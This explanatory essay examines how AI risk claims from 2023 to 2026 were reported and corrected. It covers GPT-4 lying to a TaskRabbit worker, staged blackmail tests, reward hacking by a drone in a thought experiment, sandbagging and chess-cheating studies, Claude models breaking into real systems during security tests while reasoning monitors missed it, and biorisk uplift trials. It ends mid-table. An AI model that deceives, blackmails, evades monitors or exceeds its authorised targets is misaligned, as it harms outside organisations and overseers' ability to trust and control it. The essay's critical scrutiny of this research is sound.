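In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Boing Boing (2023) reproduced the steps from the card and concluded that GPT-4 can make excuses "if it wants to accomplish a certain task". In Vice, Joseph Cox also quoted the card's description, which begins with the model messaging the worker.

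Both outlets reported the card fairly, but the card's summary had left out how the model came to be writing to that worker. The evaluators, a team at the Alignment Research Center, were exploring whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself. Their six-page transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, lets readers separate the model's contributions from the evaluators'.

| Step | Who was responsible |
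|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person | The evaluators' prompt told the model to do so |
| Getting an account and money | The evaluators supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 |
| Writing the job description and choosing a worker | The model |
| Typing and clicking on the website | A researcher, following the model's commands |
| Going back to the worker when a CAPTCHA blocked the login | A researcher, who replaced the model's own idea |
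| Inventing the vision impairment | The model |

The original task was to have a worker open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The worker did so, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed handing the problem to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted this and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot and entered the answer, but the website showed it another CAPTCHA. When the model returned to the chat, the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model gave its excuse and sent a second screenshot. By the time it submitted the second answer, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test. The model never got into the account, though popular retellings present the episode as a success.

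ARC Evals explained that it had let people help with seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. In later tests, it allowed people to change the model's output only to get past refusals. It found that its agents could complete only the easiest tasks. It also acknowledged that the TaskRabbit excerpt had attracted more attention than it expected.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had already questioned the story in a 2023 analysis of how much the evaluators had contributed. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) complained that people who cite the case seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They were right about the researcher's role, but they also wrote that the transcript was not public, when the evaluators had posted it.

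It is unclear how many people saw any of these corrections. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a later account that calls the episode perhaps the "most frightening" of GPT-4's risky behaviours and doesn't mention the human help. The essay's author, who has no technical background, became suspicious after wondering how a program that was stuck on a CAPTCHA could have paid for something online. A companion essay, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, explains that the debit card made this possible, and guesses that very few readers reached the transcript.

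GPT-4 generated the false excuse itself. The published text contains no instruction to deceive the worker, although the evaluators withheld the exact wording of some prompts and had given the model a false name to use. GPT-4 could produce a lie that served its assigned task, which was worth reporting in 2023, but it did not devise the plan and could not have carried it out alone.

### The chatbot that "taught itself" chemistry

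In the same month Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They said large language models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry. On March 26 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, posted a similar claim about ChatGPT. Nobody had programmed it to learn complicated chemistry, he wrote. "It decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked." He gave no source, so the resemblance to the talk may be a coincidence.

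Researchers filled his replies with corrections. According to The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*, nearly everything in the post was wrong. Experts told Gizmodo that the post was nonsense and that such stories could distract people from pressing questions about data regulation and transparency.

Murphy's post leaves out the training. OpenAI had chosen to train a model on an enormous amount of text, including a great deal of chemistry, and then to refine it and offer it to the public. An engineer would have had good reason to object to the word "decided", because the model made none of these choices and the word implies that it planned to study chemistry and then did so.

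But "nearly everything" is also too strong. Nobody had written the rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and a model can acquire skills its developers never aimed for. This matters for safety because a developer may not know what a model can do until someone tests it. Harvard Gazette (2026) described the same effect in physics without exaggerating it. A ChatGPT model took less than half an hour to work through black hole calculations that had taken the physicist Alex Lupsasca far longer. OpenAI had not taught it to handle complex physics problems, and it had picked up the ability by absorbing large amounts of information.

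The claim about ability has also held up better than the claim about how it arose. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports a later study in which language models outscored human chemists in every topic covered, but could not reliably reason about chemistry or judge how well they had done. A critic who took Murphy's bad explanation as proof that chatbots were bad at chemistry would soon have been wrong too.

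### The drone that attacked its operator

Two months after Murphy's post, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. According to PolitiFact's summary, he told a story about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. The drone had been rewarded in training for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who was refusing permission. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

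Hamilton used the example to argue that nobody should discuss military AI without discussing ethics. The War Zone said the anecdote sounded as if it came from the *Terminator* films. Some people who shared it online may have thought a person had died, but even in Hamilton's account it happened in a simulation.

There had been no simulation either. On June 2, 2023, the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that he also said the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

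The journalists had little chance of avoiding this error, because the story was no longer presented as hypothetical by the time they heard it. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* prints the retraction beside Hamilton's original words, which included "We trained the system". A reader would naturally take that to describe something that had happened.

Hamilton's defence is partly right. Researchers have often seen systems exploit a badly chosen reward, and engineers would recognise the logic of a drone that earns points for hitting targets and loses none for attacking whoever stops it. But the thought experiment gives no evidence of how likely a real military system is to behave this way, or whether ordinary safeguards would prevent it. Advocates can still use it as an illustration if they tell the audience it is hypothetical.

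### Staged blackmail and the lesson of the apes

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, a model played an assistant at a fictional company and had a goal to pursue. It found emails showing that an employee who might stand in its way was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to expose him. Headlines that year said that Anthropic's AI had resorted to blackmail when faced with being replaced. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have thought the employee was real.

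The headlines left out details that the researchers had disclosed. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, the published supplementary materials acknowledge that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The tests show that a model could produce blackmail in those circumstances, but not how often one would do so at an ordinary company, where it could complain to a manager or give up.

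Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise research on "scheming", which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm lasted until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs long and repeatedly begged for an orange.

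Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. In one well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had instructed the model to give wrong answers, so a reader could just as reasonably conclude that models follow instructions. Another paper, on cheating at chess, counted as attempts to confuse the opposing program some unexpected moves that might simply have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues accept its main result for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

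They also object to words such as "pretending" and "knows". According to one paper, language models often "know" when someone is evaluating them, because they can tell transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations. The critics argue that, by the same reasoning, a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes would know whether its own computer was indoors. In other cases, they think the fictional scenario used in a test makes an ordinary result sound sinister. For example, a model that receives conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may go back and forth between them, as it might if the instructions were about which of two desserts to choose.

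The dessert comparison helps identify what causes the behaviour, but it is less useful for judging the consequences. If a model sometimes ignores an order to shut down, its operator has a problem whether the cause is a wish to survive or plain confusion. Researchers who publish a single striking case do not always overstate it. The study of a model that concealed insider trading described itself as an "existence proof" and said that it drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. As Navaie noted, an existence proof is reasonable in a field that looks for worst cases. Repeating the case as though it were typical is misleading.

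Summerfield and colleagues write that scheming is possible in theory and that they want better methods because they take existential risk seriously. They also praise the field for releasing its code and data, and say that some of its papers already use proper controls. Their criticism weakens the claim that experiments had shown current models to be schemers by mid-2025, but it does not show that those models, or later ones, were safe.

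### Real intrusions and the word "breakout"

A year later, models entered real computer systems during security tests, and headlines called several of these incidents breakouts or escapes. Those terms were accurate for the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 and Kahn and Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. In that case, the models had broken out of a sandbox.

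The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment, and they got into the outside systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

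Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Some security specialists took a similar lesson from it, saying that organisations needed better controls over what such systems can reach (Simmons, 2026, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*).

In September the public learned that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a Google vice-president as saying that the model thought the three websites were part of its test and stopped when it realised that they belonged to real companies. Irregular attributed the incident to the same issue that had affected other laboratories. Meta had said in August that a similar incident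 it had disclosed involved no escape from a sandbox.

The claim became broader as other outlets picked up the story. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026) left "by Google's" out of its headline, which turned a first for one company into a first for all AI. That was false, since OpenAI had disclosed its case two months earlier. *Google’s Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known AI breakout* (The News International, 2026) made the same error in its headline, though its text limited the claim to Gemini. It also said the model "escaped sandbox". *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) used "escaped" in its headline but mentioned the misconfiguration in its summary.

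To a security engineer, an escape usually means that a program has defeated whatever was containing it, but Gemini had gone through an opening that people had left by mistake. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, avoided this confusion by saying in the headline that the test had gone wrong and mentioning human error in the line beneath. However, a reader who stopped there might have concluded that the model's behaviour was no cause for concern.

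Earlier in September, Anthropic published a second assessment that made that conclusion hard to defend for its own models. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, including one from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic confirmed that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet after it had told them they had no access. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

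But Anthropic withdrew an important part of its July account, the claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The original explanation went further than the evidence supported and made the incidents sound less serious than they were.

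In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from the systems it dealt with, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

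Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When stronger signs of a real network were added just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped it 90% of the time when it came right before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

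The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign in July, but when it later replayed the episode, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

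Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued their task recklessly. An independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR should carry more weight, since Anthropic was judging its own products and replays can't reproduce the original conditions exactly. But a company has little commercial reason to replace a flattering explanation with a damaging one, so Anthropic's revised explanation is more believable than its July account.

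The misconfiguration does not explain every incident either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from August in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. An advocate would therefore be wrong to call all of these cases breakouts, as would an engineer who blamed them all on a badly configured network.

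Anthropic's evidence on the four incidents in its assessment supports the serious conclusion that a capable model working on an assigned task may keep attacking real systems despite strong signs that they are real. It rules out the most alarming reading, in which a model plots to escape and covers its tracks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also tested monitors that look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's explanation that none of it was real.

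## Warnings that engineers could check and warnings they could not

Outsiders know about the 2026 test intrusions mainly from the AI companies' own logs, which sceptical engineers cannot search for missing details. Other warnings about AI have come with code, proofs or data that anyone can examine. Between 2023 and 2026, technical critics scrutinised a claim about biological weapons, a forecast, a report of a spying campaign and a set of attacks on encryption schemes, and they could test far more in some of these cases than in others.

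### Chatbots and biological weapons

In 2023 many safety advocates argued that companies should not release the weights of their most capable language models, partly because the models might help people make biological weapons. A company can add filters to a chatbot it runs, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Much of the evidence came from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist, and his colleagues asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, and policy papers began to cite the exercise as evidence that language models would make such weapons accessible to more people.

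The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show any added risk. Researchers call the added risk "uplift":

uplift = P(success with the internet and a model) − P(success with the internet alone)

Suppose 60% of people with a chatbot and a search engine complete a task. The chatbot's uplift is 2 percentage points if 58% would have completed it with the search engine alone, and 55 points if only 5% would have. A study that measures only the 60% can't distinguish between these cases, however alarming the chatbot's answers look.

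The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) after following every citation about biological risk in "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

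1a3orn found no good evidence for either. A surprising number of the citations led back to the classroom exercise. Another led to an essay that called it "an open question" how much better language models were than search engines at teaching such topics, and described the risks as largely speculative. The policy paper cited this essay for the statement that models could make known weapons easier for non-experts to obtain, but left out these doubts.

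1a3orn considered Anthropic's evidence the best of the set, but Anthropic did not publish the data, so outsiders could not check it. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing the company's models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing. It did not say whether the experts had spent a similar amount of time looking for the same information online. 1a3orn counted this as some evidence, but too little to base a policy on.

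A follow-up study by the same researchers also lacked a search-only group. Participants with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, and found some but not all of the information on the researchers' checklist. The researchers had removed the safeguards from one version and given it extra training on scientific papers. After critics objected that this training might explain the results, the researchers revised the paper to say that the model had learned nothing from it, but they added no experiment to show this. In the debate that followed, members of the team agreed that without a search-only group their study could not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, and said their main concern was future models.

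1a3orn's critique also contained a technical inaccuracy. 1a3orn described the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but readers pointed out that the paper did not recommend banning existing ones and explicitly did not claim that they were already too risky. Both sides kept switching between present and future systems. One commenter complained that supporters of open models always rebutted a claim about today's chatbots that no serious person was making. Another replied that an author of the Llama study had said that same week that releasing Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

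1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had supported many of the organisations in the chain of citations, and suggested that it had either overlooked the missing control group or got the science it wanted. The essay gives no evidence for choosing between these explanations. One reader in the discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* was not sure the charge was right, but argued that it mattered more than the scientific one because either explanation would count against the funder.

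In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published the missing comparison. Twelve teams of three people planned imaginary attacks, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while the others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, however, RAND could have detected only a large effect.

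OpenAI published a bigger trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI used. The result supported 1a3orn's view that nobody had demonstrated an uplift, but groups of 25 were too small to rule one out.

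Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In a trial for the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people with only the internet averaged 25% on a written planning task, and people who also had the model averaged 63%. Anthropic then released the model with stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer rule out a serious risk. The groups were small and Anthropic withheld the tasks, so outsiders could check little more than they could in 2023, although there was now a control group.

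The most informative test was a laboratory study, "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology". From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of practical biology tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success rate at 1.4 times that of the other group, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 2.6. In a separate study of biology problems solved at a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them.

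Together these results suggest that models now help a good deal with written work, while practical skill remains an obstacle, as 1a3orn's uranium comparison would predict. All of the results come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Estimating danger from a test score takes a further step, which Righetti (2025) covers in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that much depends on who the tools help most. A small uplift for people with a laboratory may matter more than a large one for people without one.

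### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The group argued that this timing was plausible, though 2027 was no author's median forecast, the year by which they gave even odds of this happening. The group also released the model behind its dates, so anyone with some programming experience could rerun it.

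In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which went through the equations and the code, which was only about 300 lines long. Much of the argument concerned "time horizons", the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a person would need for the hardest software tasks that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. Time horizons had been doubling every several months. One way to forecast when AI could replace human programmers is to extend this trend until the tasks are long enough.

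The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, T. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to a faster, "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total never reaches 10T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes five months, then 10 doublings take about 33 months, 20 take 44 months and 40 take 49 months. With exponential growth, they would take 50, 100 and 200 months. On the superexponential curve, time horizons become infinite after 50 months, whether today's models can handle tasks of an hour or of a second. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and much less on measurements of current AI than a reader might suppose.

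titotal thought the arguments for this curve were conceptually weak. Even the version labelled exponential was not really exponential, because the code also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. titotal found fault with a more complicated second method in the forecast too, and complained that a graph the authors had used to present their work did not show what the model calculated. Several of these problems would have been invisible in the written description alone.

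The forecasters were open and helpful in correspondence, according to titotal, and one of them, Eli Lifland, checked the critique for errors before it was published. Lifland had also released an updated model on June 8, which titotal thought addressed some of the objections but left most of them unanswered. The forecasters defended their model as the least bad one available, and said that publishing it showed where their dates came from and let people such as titotal find its faults.

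Other readers disagreed about how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance but objects that he demands too close a match with past data in several places and did not need to put "bad" in the title. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the critique but argues that such models can still be useful. Its author had earlier experimented with the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero, but had missed several of the other problems. Although the code was available, finding those problems required someone to spend a great deal of unpaid time reading it.

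The group replaced its model around the end of 2025 and has revised its forecasts repeatedly since. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for programming. New models had kept improving quickly, and the group now estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months.

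In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and that experts strongly disagreed about superexponential growth, which led to vastly different forecasts. titotal had made much the same point a year earlier. The update added two other ways of estimating the date, using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. It also judged that events so far were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the original story.

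On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the "AI 2027" story.

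METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, a wide range for an input that moved the forecast so far. The speed-up also describes work inside a private company, so outsiders can check the forecast's arithmetic more easily than this input. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

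titotal's critique showed that the 2025 model gave little support to an early date. If a model produces an early date almost whatever measurements go into it, its output tells a reader very little about the world. But other reasons for expecting an early date did not depend on the model, and some of them have become stronger since. Even so, the November update does not vindicate the old model. If 2027 does turn out to be the year, the superexponential curve of 2025 will still have been poorly justified.

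titotal's greatest worry was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a shoddy model. One reader asked in reply which less shoddy model they should use instead. A person choosing a career has to assume something about the future, and refusing to forecast does not avoid the choice. A sensible response to the critique would have been to hold a much wider range of dates, including early ones.

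### The report of AI-run espionage

Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group from using Claude to spy on about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explained that the attackers had divided their work into small tasks and told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

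Many security engineers were annoyed that Anthropic's report left out indicators of compromise, which companies usually publish when they expose a hacking campaign. Defenders search their own records for these traces, such as internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their malicious files. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the consultant "Kostas T", who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint to CyberScoop and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Other specialists thought the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking.

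PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also describes scepticism about the percentage. Indicators could have helped an outsider confirm that an intrusion had happened, and perhaps who was behind it, but they could not have verified the percentage, because a server under attack records the same traffic whether a person or a model composed the commands. Only Anthropic's logs of the attackers' conversations with Claude could show how much of the work the model did. Even with those logs, "80–90% of the campaign" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether it is a share of commands, hours or decisions.

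Anthropic reported that it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities, so the victims may have received details that the public did not. A day after publishing the report, the company corrected its statement that the AI made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. An engineer would have had reason to doubt the original figure, which was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. SC Media was more patient than most critics, noting that victims and governments often need time to investigate before they can confirm anything.

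A year later, attacks with AI agents were common enough that their existence was no longer in doubt. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks". Anyone who had dismissed the whole idea as marketing in 2025 was wrong about the trend. Beaumont's technical point also held up. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This evidence doesn't confirm the identity of the 2025 attackers or the 80–90% figure.

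### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic gave its critics much more to examine in July 2026, when it published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer prove who sent a message. Its designers meant HAWK to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signature schemes in use, and it had survived two rounds of review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher managed the project and gave occasional, mostly nontechnical guidance.

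HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could be used in an attack, but nobody had shown that one could feasibly be found in HAWK's lattice. The model found one, which lets an attacker search for the secret key much faster, although the search time still grows exponentially with the size of the key.

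| Version of HAWK | Estimated cost of an attack before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (small test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions, which The Hacker News (2026) reported, are counts of elementary computing steps, or gates, so they are not directly comparable with those for HAWK-256. Attacking either of the larger versions remains impractical. Anthropic said the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, meaning that keys would have to be twice as long to restore the lost security. The exponents in the table fall by 28% to 41%, so "half" is only a loose description, but the attack still reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256 by a factor of about 67 million.

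Engineers could test Anthropic's attack on HAWK-256 themselves, because the company released the code, which can also generate fresh keys. A doubter could generate a key pair, give the program only the public key and see whether it recovered the secret key within a few hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the announcement, but as Qtonic Quantum pointed out, Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had had weeks to check it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presented the result as evidence both of AI's promise and of the difficulty of securing digital communications for the future, even though the university's own researchers had helped to design HAWK.

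On the same day, Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to verify. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, scrambles each block in at least ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin it has. The model made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and then takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, so no one can run it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method, which the model had found in a week, was correct.

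*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, accepts that the HAWK attack is very meaningful and expects the scheme to be abandoned, but is unsure how real the AES speed-up would prove if someone worked out every detail. The post also treats the AES result as less important in itself, so ease of checking does not fully explain the different reactions to the two results. Anthropic had been careful with both claims, stating near the top of its announcement that no software in use was affected and that the full AES cipher was not broken.

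The November results were more abstract. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the main foundation of the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. In one paper it described a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a fixed number of components, the running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of each component. In a simplified example with base-2 logarithms, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The difference shows why mathematicians would find the result striking, though these figures don't measure the computation needed for real attacks.

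The attack did not break the new standards, although a reader could easily conclude from this that it had. On the same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks do, and those are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack. Its advantage appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding components.

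The panel also noted that Anthropic had not found, among other things, any improvement in attacks with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, warned that the attack would probably improve, and urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics. Otto (2026) repeated this message in the headline of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, which ended "not a reason to worry". On December 3 NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

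The proofs had also passed a machine check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument, as The Record reported in "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say". This removes most doubt about the reasoning. However, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* had warned in July, such proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, which often takes a human expert to check. A computer can confirm that an algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, but the public needed the panel to learn whether, for example, a bank should change its software.

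### The weaknesses nobody would describe

Two days after the lattice papers came out, US agencies announced that AI companies had made other "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods.

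The response was much less orderly than the one to the lattice papers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes "increasingly dire speculation" that attackers had broken widely used encryption, or that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Specialists had to work from clues. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, tried to infer the affected system from the list of algorithms in the government's guidance. The security expert Bruce Schneier relayed a source's claim that a common method had been "broken", adding that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

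The undisclosed weaknesses are a useful comparison with the lattice papers because both involved Anthropic, unreleased models and cryptography, and the news of them broke within days of each other. Outsiders had proofs and an independent cost estimate for the lattice papers, and the discussion quickly settled on what the result meant. They had neither for the undisclosed weaknesses, and the discussion was mostly about what the result might be. But the undisclosed weaknesses also affect systems in use now, so they would have caused more alarm even if outsiders could have checked them.

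### How much checking explains

| Warning | What outsiders could test | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 2023 | The design of the studies and the chain of citations | AI companies' tests with experts |
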